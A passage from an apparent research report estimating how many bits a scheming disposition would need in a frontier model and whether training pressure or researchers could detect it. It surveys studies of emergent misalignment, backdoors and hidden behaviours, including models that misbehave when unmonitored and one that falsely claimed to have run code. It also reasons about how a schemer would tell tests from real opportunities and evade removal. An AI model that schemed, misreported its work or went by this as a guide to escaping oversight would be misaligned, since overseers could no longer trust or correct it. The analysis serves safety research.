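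Thede and colleagues also report that general training data protected the models no better than legal data did. Their general data came from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers, and not from the models' own pretraining, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict the result with 1% of old text. Marek and colleagues found that ordinary training on substitute text made forgetting worse in the Llama model, while a penalty for changed predictions on the same text prevented it. To stop drift, the added text has to preserve the model's old predictions, and a new set of model answers may change them further.

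The amount of fine-tuning also complicates comparisons between model sizes. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that forgetting in the Pythia family of open models fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. It attributes the difference to the largest models having received far fewer fine-tuning tokens per parameter, and reports that they forget more when training continues. The law of Bethune and colleagues only partly supports this explanation, because its exponent for size is larger than its exponent for fine-tuning tokens in all twelve kinds of text. At equal tokens per parameter, a larger model would therefore still forget less, by a factor of about 2.8 for each tenfold increase in size for scientific papers.

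*A Deafening Silence* traces forgetting to the output vectors of tokens that never appear in the new text. Next-token training lowers the probability of these tokens at every step, so a model fine-tuned on code gradually becomes less likely to produce words that occur only in ordinary prose. A change to the training procedure reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% across seven models, mostly without harming what they learned. The models stayed the same size, so at least that share of the forgetting was avoidable.

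Studies disagree about whether larger models forget less mostly because they measure different things over different ranges of size. The benefit of size is clearest in loss or accuracy on the old task, mostly among small models. For fine-tuning on scientific papers, the law of Bethune and colleagues predicts a rise in loss of about 0.02 nats at 4 billion parameters and 0.002 at 80 billion. In models as large as those in CapTrack, changes in habits could easily hide an effect this small. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), a theoretical study of forgetting and scale, also describes the earlier evidence as mixed and cites work in which longer training removed the benefit of size.

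*The Importance of Being Lazy* found that the effect of scale depended on whether training changed the network's internal features or left them mostly unchanged.

### Training methods compared at a fixed size

Comparing two training methods on the same model avoids these difficulties, because both have the same capacity to work with. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They trained some by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, and others by reinforcement learning. At equal performance on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while the supervised ones lost a good deal.

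The model forgot more when its answers on the new task had moved further from the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this shift by the KL divergence, the extra loss, in nats, when the fine-tuned model predicts the original model's answers. In a small image network, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

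Reinforcement learning moves the answers less because it starts from answers that the model already gives. Let π₀(S) be the probability that the original model answers a question correctly. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers and drops the rest:

q(y) = π₀(y)/π₀(S) for every correct answer y

The closest policy that always succeeds diverges from the original model by −ln π₀(S), where π₀(S) is the original model's probability of success. This divergence is measured in the opposite direction from the earlier one, but it predicted forgetting almost as well in the image network. A model that already succeeds one time in five has to move only 1.6 nats to reach that policy. Supervised training on one particular answer that the model would have given one time in a million requires it to move 13.8 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that,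 under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct policy. When they trained the image network on supervised answers chosen to require the least change, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In its simplified model, this happens when the original policy has several distinct kinds of answer, as a language model's arguably does. When the policy has only one kind, supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting.

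Supervised training gave the same trade-off between new and old abilities in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which is further evidence that a lack of capacity alone doesn't explain forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues still leave open whether limited capacity helps explain why a larger divergence causes more forgetting.

A disposition that grew out of reinforcement learning would probably begin with behaviour the model already showed occasionally, and forgetting is mildest in that case. So a model that kept its old abilities through reinforcement learning could still have acquired such a disposition.

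Two studies cast doubt on adapters' reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning. In CapTrack, lower-rank adapters forgot less only because they learned less about law. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter network on mathematics, an adapter learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so if a model forgets something when an adapter is added, the adapter's output must be interfering with the old computation. A model can therefore forget something without losing it from the original weights.

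### Overtrained models

Marek and colleagues' Spanish experiment suggests that heavily overtrained models should be harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion before instruction training, but up to 3% worse afterward. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. But it was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the decline might still appear with more pretraining.

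A model may forget during fine-tuning even if it has spare capacity. Springer and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of small networks, and the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a network had trained. The noise gave the networks nothing new to store, so it couldn't have displaced old content by competing for space. Longer training evidently makes the weights more sensitive to any change. Storing information densely could cause that sensitivity, but so could other features of training. The same ambiguity makes quantization damage hard to interpret.

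Early training can also interfere with later learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and then mainly on English. These models had a higher final loss on English than models trained on English throughout. The second group saw far more English, so the comparison is not quite fair. In simpler image experiments, however, small networks first trained on random labels failed to learn a task that networks of the same size learned well when it came first. The small networks had enough capacity for the task, but later training could not reorganise them to use it. Harwani and Zheng found that this problem almost disappeared in sufficiently large networks.

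### Forgetting as a test of a frontier model

Forgetting after ordinary fine-tuning provides almost no evidence about whether a frontier model has spare capacity. A developer could learn more by adding a penalty for changed predictions. But if the model then learned the new task with no measurable decline in its earlier performance, that would show only that it had room for that task.

That precision is far too low to detect a small disposition. By the estimates given earlier, displacing a million bits of rare facts from a model with 1 trillion parameters would raise its loss by at most a few millionths of a nat. Raising the learning rate again adds about 0.05 nats, more than 10,000 times as much.

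The test also misses the content that a model with no spare capacity would lose first. A fact that appears once in 200 billion tokens will almost certainly be missing from a small sample of old text, so the sample doesn't directly protect it. A model could pass the test after losing many thousands of such facts.

A developer could test for this by listing rare facts that the model knows before fine-tuning and including half of them in the old text. If protecting that half made the model forget more of the other half, the facts would be competing for room. If the model forgot no more of the other half, it probably had room for all of them. None of the studies above includes this comparison.

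For now, the best guide is the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Networks trained on about 100 tokens per parameter had room for tens of millions of tokens of new material, while the one network that clearly ran out of room had been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens has a ratio of 20, well within the range where small networks had spare capacity. This is an extrapolation, since such a model is nearly 800 times as large as the largest network in the tests with old text, but Bethune and colleagues' law implies that forgetting becomes milder with size.

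## How many bits a scheming disposition would need

Whether a scheming disposition would displace anything else in a frontier model depends on the disposition's size and the model's spare capacity. Nobody has measured the size of a scheming disposition that arose on its own. The best available evidence comes from dividing the disposition into parts and from experiments that look for the smallest weight change that alters a model's behaviour.

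### The parts of the disposition

A schemer needs a long-term goal, the inference that doing well in training serves that goal, a judgement of when to act otherwise, and the skill to do so. Carlsmith treats the inference and the judgement as extra reasoning that other models can do without. For each part, a capable model may already store what it needs and have to add only a link, meaning weights through which one existing concept influences another. Otherwise it has to store something new. A link takes few bits, since specifying two features among a million takes only about 39.

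To acquire a schemer's goal, a model would probably only have to add a connection from a concept it already has to its own choices. Any model trained on human text has concepts of survival, wealth and influence, and has learned that people pursue them for decades.

The inference needs few additional bits because the model can learn what it requires from ordinary training text. Novels and histories describe many people who behave well until they are promoted, and technical writing explains how AI training works. If the model stored the conclusion instead of inferring it each time, it would need only a link between being in training and doing whatever training rewards.

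Deciding when to act is the part of a scheming disposition most likely to require information the model doesn't already have. The model has to tell real opportunities from tests, and human text has few examples of that decision. It probably already recognizes the cues, such as a password left conveniently in view, but it would need new weights to combine them. If it uses 20 cues, choosing each from a million features takes about 20 bits and recording its importance might take another 4, for a total of about 480 bits.

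A model would learn most of the skills needed for scheming anyway, because ordinary tasks reward programming, planning and persuasion, and predicting fiction requires some grasp of how liars talk. A schemer might also need skills that no training task calls for. Gradient descent would have no signal from which to develop those skills, so the model would have to improvise them from general ability when it needed them. This is a strong reason to doubt that a scheming disposition would include a large body of expertise used only for scheming.

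### Carlsmith's estimate for goals

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a concept like honesty can take up. If a model with 1 trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts of that complexity, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes up at most a million parameters on average.

A schemer needs these concepts anyway, so the comparison depends on how many bits it takes to turn one into a goal. Carlsmith pictures the model's concepts as entries in a database and its goal as a pointer to one of them. With 2^50 entries, or about 10^15, a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an honest goal would take at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest scheming goal, a difference of one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

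He uses this figure as an upper bound on the bits a schemer could save, but by the same reasoning it is also an upper bound on the bits a scheming goal could add. An honest model needs a pointer too, so the net difference may be close to zero.

The estimate of 10^15 concepts is generous. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters has room for only 0.002 to 0.0036 bits per concept, so most concepts would have to be combinations of a much smaller set of basic ones. If there are a million basic concepts, a pointer to one takes 20 bits.

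The pointer itself is the weaker assumption, and Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on it. A network has no numbered list of concepts to point to. If a link needs its own neuron, it takes up about 30,000 weights, or 600 times Carlsmith's figure, although nearly all the information in those weights would describe directions the network already has. Even then, the link would use only about one in 33 million of the model's weights.

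A network may also have no single place for a goal. Carlsmith calls this "messy" goal-directedness, in contrast to the "clean" kind, where a model has separate parts for knowledge, planning and goals. If a model's behavior comes from many habits, a new goal might have to change a lot of them. Changing a thousand habits at 40 bits each would take 40,000 bits. Reaching 100 million bits would require changing 2.5 million habits, which is hard to reconcile with a model that learns the goal as one thing.

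### Thirteen trained parameters

Experiments on the smallest useful change to a network began before the present interest in scheming. Aghajanyan and colleagues, in a 2020 paper on what they called intrinsic dimension, fine-tuned language models while allowing the weights to move in only a few random directions:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the full list of pretrained weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of numbers to train. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest z that gives good performance. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) summarises the result as showing that a few hundred dimensions are enough.

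The most striking recent result is much smaller. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA. An ordinary adapter of the lowest rank has about 3 million parameters in a model with 8 billion, because it needs separate numbers for every row and column of every matrix it changes. TinyLoRA takes its directions from the model instead. It splits each weight matrix W into simple components, ordered by strength, and keeps the strongest two. In the standard notation for this split, U and V hold the directions of these components and Σ their strengths. The changed matrix is

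W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Each P is a small, fixed random matrix, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the total number trained can be as low as one.

Morris and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school maths problems, using reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct final answer. Training 13 parameters of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%, and training just one added about 4 points.

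Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains many details irrelevant to correctness, and that supervised training pushes the model to store them all. A reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit. With four attempts at each problem and three passes over the set, the whole training run supplied at most 90,000 bits of reward.

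Training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the same model's average score on a broader set of six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. In a 3-billion-parameter model, training 16 parameters gave less than a third of the full gain. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance, and Morris and colleagues expect that a handful may be enough for many tasks in a trillion-parameter model. If so, the size of a disposition would not grow with the model, so its share of the weights would shrink.

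The 26 bytes do not contain arithmetic. Morris and colleagues think the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. A comparison table in the paper fits this explanation. It uses a baseline from another study that puts the model at 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so a good part of the 15-point gain may come from how the model sets out its answers. The result is limited to mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems.

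Reinforcement learning does not always work with so few parameters. Sehanobish and Lovering trained small subsets of an adapter's parameters in models that had received only pretraining. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, training 10,000 randomly chosen entries raised GSM8K accuracy only from 9.5% to 9.8%. Training 10,000 entries with consistently strong gradients raised it to about 64%, slightly more than training the complete adapter did. Successive gradients in reinforcement learning mostly cancel, so only a few weights change steadily in a useful direction. Listing 10,000 positions among 20 million would take about 12 bits per position, but a short procedure and ten example problems are enough to recover over 90% of them. Ordinary training adjusts every weight and can find the useful ones without a list, so the result is more a warning about experiments that train very few parameters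 than evidence that a disposition must be large.

### Drawing out an ability and teaching one

The 13-parameter result fits a wider pattern in which bringing out an ability a model already has takes far less change to the model than teaching it a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands. At 2 bits per parameter, closing up to half of the gap takes 20 to 200 bits, and closing 95% takes several thousand to several tens of thousands of bits.

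Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to count the bits directly. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, and subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the answers are random, the finished model does no better on new examples and the expected EDL is zero. If the answers follow a rule, EDL measures how much the model has learned that carries over to new cases.

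A single example may be enough to pick out a rule the model already has. If the model has a million candidate rules and the example fits only one, the example settles a choice worth 20 bits, even if its answer is just yes or no. EDL, however, credits the example with no more bits than the answer contains. *Bits That Count* applies EDL to real models and finds that a few bits from one example can often unlock a large part of their best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacks, to a comparable level, takes orders of magnitude more bits.

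However, EDL is a poor measure of a hidden disposition. A rule that lowers loss by 1 bit on one input in a million lowers the average by only a millionth of a bit, so a model could learn exactly when to defect with EDL barely changing. Donoway and colleagues also stress that EDL concerns a network's predictions, not the information in its internal representations.

A more useful bound in their argument is that fine-tuning adds no more information to a model than the training recipe and data contain, however many weights it changes. This is because someone with the original model, the recipe and the data could rebuild the fine-tuned model exactly. A thousand question-and-answer pairs of 300 tokens each, at 2 bits per token, come to 600,000 bits. The bound is much looser for long reinforcement learning, where a billion attempts with one bit of reward each could in principle add up to a billion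 bits.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, by Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained model's top-ranked token differed from the original's at only 1% to 4% of positions, and it was nearly always among the original's top five. Substituting just those tokens into the original model's output reproduced the whole gain in accuracy. An adapter with 0.27% to 0.49% of the model's parameters also reproduced the gain after training on 100 problems. As a share of the model, that is millions of times larger than 13 parameters, but Akgül and colleagues were not looking for the smallest adapter that would work.

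Scheming might likewise consist mostly of choosing differently at a few decisive points. The comparison is only partly reassuring for anyone who hopes scheming would use a lot of capacity, since a change of plan that affects one token in a hundred can change everything that follows.

### Broad misalignment from small adapters

Emergent misalignment is more relevant to hidden motives than mathematics is. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as insecure code, begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This isn't scheming, since the model hardly hides the behavior, but it shows how little it takes to change a model's apparent character.

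The adapters can be very small. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* reports that an adapter on one layer is enough to cause emergent misalignment in a model with 32 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the effect is, uses a set-up from earlier work with a single rank-1 adapter in a model with 14 billion parameters. Depending on which matrix it changes, such an adapter has roughly 6,000 to 19,000 numbers, or 12,000 to 38,000 bits at 2 bits each. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* changes no weights and instead adds one vector to the model's activations. The vector was chosen to make the model write malicious code in a single example, but the model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent misalignment on a budget*, though, vectors derived from the adapter only partly reproduced its effect.

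The most detailed study of adapter size is Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 samples of insecure code with adapters of different ranks, then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. The parameter counts below assume that the adapters cover all the main matrices in every layer.

| Trained part | Trained parameters | Misaligned answers |
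|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 8 million | 10.4% |
| Rank 8 | 67 million | 7.4% |
| Rank 32 | 270 million | 5.1% |
| Rank 64 | 540 million | 1.3% |
| All weights | 32 billion | 0.3% |

The smallest adapter caused the most misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to the model's "persona" for misaligned behaviour, a direction in its activations that existed before this training. With few parameters to adjust, the easiest change was apparently to strengthen that persona, which is somewhat inclined to write bad code. With more parameters, training could produce a separate solution for insecure code without strengthening the persona. The rate of insecure code did rise with rank, though unevenly. Transferring the persona's direction to another model with the same pretraining produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

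The pattern depends on model size and training data. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the rate stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on openly bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, so ample capacity does not always prevent the effect. An earlier analysis, *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested whether scarce capacity causes the problem. The results were noisy. They fit the theory on some questions but not others, and misalignment persisted at high ranks.

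If Drake and Eberstadt are right about insecure code, a shortage of capacity could weaken the capacity argument. Training would be less likely to build a separate policy and more likely to reuse whatever the model already has, including an unwanted persona. The comparison is loose, because their adapters limited what fine-tuning could add, while the capacity argument concerns the whole network. Still, a disposition made of links is the kind that a network short of capacity could most easily fit.

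Other evidence also points to reuse. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three misaligned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. All three relied on some of the same attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, and restoring the original contributions of five heads reduced the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that ordinary training data can unintentionally teach models to misbehave only in certain contexts. It also cites a study in which a hidden trigger made models switch language, largely by acting through heads that already encoded the output language. The part of a disposition that recognises when to act may therefore need less new machinery than one would suppose.

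When researchers deliberately give a model a hidden behaviour, it generally keeps its ordinary benchmark scores. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for instance, such models still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly. This rules out a large drop in performance, but not one as small as displacing a million bits would cause.

### What a small update leaves out

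The size of an update measures what training added to a particular model, which is only part of what the resulting behaviour uses. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained turn a model that can nearly solve a problem into one that solves it, but they would do nothing for a network with random weights.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use this difference to find hidden behaviours. They fine-tune a model on open examples of a bad behaviour, letting only a random fraction p of the parameters change. They then divide the strength of the resulting behaviour by its strength when all the parameters can change. A ratio near 1 means the small update was enough, which suggests that the model already had the behaviour.

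The method was tested on five versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each trained to misbehave in a different way when told that nobody would review its answers. Ten other attempts to expose the behaviours failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. With 5% of the parameters free to change, four of the five models recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour but much less of the other models' behaviours. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. At 5% of an adapter's parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

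So two models can show the same behaviour after fine-tuning even if one needed a much larger update than the other. If the original model already contained most of a scheming disposition, we could learn almost nothing about how much capacity the whole disposition uses from the tiny update that completed it.

The capacity argument should still usually count only the added bits, since an honest model would also keep its understanding of deception, and probably even a villainous persona. But pretraining might also leave fragments of a disposition that don't help with anything. Those would belong in the schemer's total, although no fine-tuning experiment would include them.

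A change that takes few bits to describe can also affect many weights. TinyLoRA's 26 bytes alter many large matrices at once, along the strongest directions in each. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't show whether this disturbed anything else. In principle, a rule of a few hundred bits could fill a billion weights if training implemented it inefficiently. The experiments show how compact a change can be when researchers limit its size, but ordinary training has no such limit and could spread the same change over the entire network.

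A scheming disposition may need more bits to be reliable. Even the most misaligned version in the table above gave acceptable or incoherent answers about 90% of the time. Training would soon remove a schemer whose good behaviour was as inconsistent, so that it behaved well in 90% of its training and revealed itself in the rest. A schemer has to behave well across millions of varied tasks and still recognise a real opportunity. If its existing concepts are too vague for that, it will need extra weights to sharpen them, and these experiments don't show how many.

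Above all, the only hidden dispositions whose size researchers have tried to bound are ones they trained into models directly, usually with examples of the behaviour they wanted. A model that became a schemer naturally would do so because of a goal of its own, and there is no such model to measure.

### Three sizes for the disposition

The evidence does not support a single figure, so this report uses three sizes. The table applies them to a model with 1 trillion parameters, at 2 bits per parameter.

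| Case | Bits | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between existing concepts | 1,000 | 500 | 1 part in 2 billion |
| Large adapter | 100 million | 50 million | 0.005% |
| Largely separate policy | 20 billion or more | 10 billion or more | 1% or more |

The first figure comes from adding up the parts. A pointer to the goal takes up to 50 bits, and a link that joins the goal, training and reward takes about 60. The rule for judging when to act takes 480 in the example above, and a link to the necessary skills takes about 40. The total is 630 bits, which I round up to 1,000 to allow some room for specifying the strengths of the links. The rounded figure is about five times the size of the update that improved mathematics in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The estimate assumes that the model's concepts are precise enough to use as they are, and that training finds an efficient way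 to connect them.

The second case drops both assumptions. An adapter of rank 8 on all the main matrices of a 32-billion-parameter model can hold about 130 million bits, and Mitrani Hadida and colleagues used adapters of that rank to give a large open model a mild scheming disposition. Their adapters probably held much less about scheming than they had room for. A hundred million bits would be enough to store 2.5 million links, or a great many exceptions and special cases, so it is a cautious upper estimate for a disposition that still relies on the model's ordinary knowledge and skills.

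In the third case, the scheming disposition has its own copy of much of what the model already has, such as a second set of plans or separate machinery for deciding what to do. Nothing in the experiments suggests that training builds dispositions this way. The model would have to learn the same things twice, even though the first copy was available and the second brought no extra reward. The case still matters because the capacity argument is strongest there, and because a disposition that formed very early in training, before the model had much for it to reuse, might have needed some machinery of its own.

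## The estimated loss cost, and whether training would notice it

Dividing each of the three disposition sizes, in bits, by 2 gives the number of parameters the disposition takes up. Multiplying that number by the amount one parameter lowers the loss gives the rise in loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, one parameter lowers the loss by about 1.1 × 10^−14 nats in a dense model with 1 trillion parameters.

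| Disposition | Bits | Parameters | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between existing concepts | 1,000 | 500 | 6 × 10^−12 |
| Large adapter | 100 million | 50 million | 6 × 10^−7 |
| Largely separate policy | 20 billion | 10 billion | 1 × 10^−4 |

These figures assume that the weights have no spare capacity. They also leave out the capacity an honest motive would use in the disposition's place, so the net increase in loss could be smaller.

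In a model with 1 billion parameters, each parameter is worth 11,000 times as much. The adapter-sized disposition would fill 5% of that network and raise its loss by about 0.006 nats. To find what would raise loss by even 0.001 nats at 1 trillion parameters, let f be the fraction of parameters lost and solve

0.0323 × [(1 − f)^(−0.3478) − 1] = 0.001

This gives f ≈ 0.084, so the disposition would have to take up about 8% of the weights. That is 84 billion parameters, nearly 1,700 times as many as the large adapter has.

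### Variation between identical runs

Two training runs with the same design, data and settings do not end at exactly the same loss. Random seeds determine the starting weights and the order of the text, and small differences grow during training.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats in the final loss of a 50-million-parameter model trained five times on 6 billion tokens. The limited amount of test text accounts for little of this, contributing an error of only about 0.0006. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) trained small models with seven seeds each and found that the variation shrinks as the loss falls. For models with a loss below 3, it assumes a standard deviation of 0.002 on one collection of web text and 0.01 on another. Translation models varied by about 0.0025 in *Scaling Laws for Neural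 Machine Translation* (2021).

The variation was larger, at 0.0082, in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens. Changing just the starting weights gave 0.0076, and changing just the order of the text gave 0.0072. The 0.0082 is less than the roughly 0.0105 that independent effects of those sizes would have produced together, which the paper relates to earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation. A disposition that altered training slightly could therefore change the final loss by thousandths of a nat in either direction, however much capacity it took to store.

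No comparable figure exists for a frontier model, where each repeat would cost as much as the original run. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that repeats are uncommon even between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The study used three seeds at each of three sizes up to 3.1 billion parameters. Most of its comparisons could rule out only improvements larger than 0.002 to 0.005 nats, though one could rule out improvements larger than 0.0003 nats.

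### What a researcher could measure

Suppose a researcher trains n models with the disposition and n without it, and the final loss has a standard deviation of σ. A difference of δ between the two averages stands out by two standard errors when

n = 8σ²/δ²

With σ at 0.002, detecting the largely separate policy would take about 2,500 runs of each kind, the adapter-sized disposition about 100 million, and the thousand-bit disposition 10^18. Even if variation at 1 trillion parameters were only 0.0001 nats, it would be nearly 200 times the loss increase from the adapter-sized disposition. In the model with 1 billion parameters, a few runs should be enough to detect a rise of 0.006 nats, so the capacity argument is testable at that size.

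Using the same seeds for both groups would reduce the noise somewhat. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared loss curves from a 124-million-parameter model. Averaged over training, the loss differed by roughly 0.011 to 0.016 nats between runs with different seeds, and by about 0.002 nats between runs with the same seeds and suitably matched learning rates. Even the smaller difference is thousands of times the adapter-sized cost.

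A developer might instead look for a shortfall against a forecast, but errors as large as those reported for Delphi, a family of open models trained to one recipe, would hide the extra loss from all three dispositions. The model card for one of them, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, reports that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters. That is an error of up to 0.004 nats on a loss of 2 nats. *Meta Models* (2026) forecast the loss of the large Delphi runs on a standard test collection, with errors of 0.005 and 0.006 nats at two levels of computation and 0.032 at the highest.

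Benchmark scores are an even worse guide. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Perplexity was relatively stable, but accuracy on most tests varied greatly even when only the starting weights changed.

### Carlsmith's two readings

Training might respond to an increase in loss that no researcher could measure. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways in which training could select against a solution that uses more parameters. On the reading he calls "contributors to reward", training selects only for performance, and saving parameters matters because the model can use them to perform better. The capacity argument takes this form, with lower loss in place of higher reward. On the "extra criteria" reading, training is also biased toward solutions that use fewer parameters, even between two networks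 that perform equally well. Carlsmith compares this to someone who is trying hard to buy the cheapest house but also has other tastes that nobody understands well.

The increases in loss in the table matter only on the reading about performance. A built-in preference for solutions that use little capacity could also work against a schemer in a network with half its capacity unused, so evidence for such a preference is not evidence that frontier models are short of capacity. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, suggested to Carlsmith that the two readings are different views of the same question. Carlsmith was not convinced that the distinction is irrelevant, and it clearly matters for the capacity argument.

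Carlsmith also gives a reason to think that training can select strongly among goals. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of candidates. A hundred extra steps would then overcome the imbalance, and he understands that a model with over a trillion parameters may go through more than a million steps. But a step can eliminate candidates based on performance only if their performance differs enough to affect the gradient.

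### Small slopes and noisy steps

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it does not depend on a comparison between two finished networks, each with its own random history. Even a very slight slope can push the weights in the same direction throughout training. Whether that push has any effect depends on how large it is relative to the noise from estimating the slope on one batch at a time.

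Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, measured this noise in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The noise kept the weights jittering around their best values, which added about 110 times the final learning rate to the loss, or 0.066 nats at a learning rate of 0.0006. According to their theory, about 5 million steep directions share this added loss equally, so each accounts for about 1.3 × 10^−8 nats. The thousand-bit disposition would add less than a two-thousandth of one direction's share to the loss.

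Most directions are flatter, and there the weights drift instead of jittering around one point. For a rough estimate, suppose that removing the disposition means moving the weights a distance of 1 in a single direction, and that the loss falls evenly by δ along the way. Suppose also that the training method divides each step by the usual size of the gradient noise, s, roughly as the common method Adam does. Over T steps with learning rate η, the slope moves the weights by ηTδ/s, while the noise moves them by about η√T. The ratio of the two is

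√T × δ/s

With a million steps and the noise that Liu and colleagues measured, 7 × 10^−5, the slope would move the weights 0.00008 times as far as the noise for the thousand-bit disposition, 8 times as far for the adapter-sized one and 1,600 times as far for the separate policy. Gradient descent could thus act on a loss cost that a researcher would need 100 million runs to detect, but chance would largely determine what happened to the smallest disposition. A frontier model may well have less noise per weight, but even with a hundredth of the noise, the slope would move the weights less than 1% as far as the noise in the thousand-bit case.

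This estimate favors the capacity argument because it assumes that the loss falls steadily as the disposition weakens. The disposition raises the loss only by occupying weights that could do something more useful, so weakening it does not help until something more useful occupies those weights. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which does not reflect that later gain. Even the adapter-sized disposition could therefore survive training.

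Training also leaves larger differences than these in place. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared models that differed only in their random seeds, along with pairs of closely related models. The models disagreed about the next token, and averaging their predictions lowered the loss. This disagreement shrinks slowly with size, and the fitted exponents imply that networks 1,000 times larger would still have between 25% and 57% as much.

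### Built-in preferences for cheaper solutions

There is evidence, mostly from small networks, that training removes unnecessary parts even when they do not raise the loss. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, studied weights attached to irrelevant inputs. For simple linear networks, they prove that each training step multiplies such a weight, on average, by

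1 − ηa·E[x²] − η²a²c²/(2b)

Here x is the irrelevant input, E[x²] is its average square, b is the batch size, a depends on the later layers, and c depends on how much the input varies. The last term appears only when training uses small batches. In their experiments, networks trained on small batches reached losses similar to those of networks trained on the full data set, but only small batches reliably cleared the irrelevant weights from the first layer.

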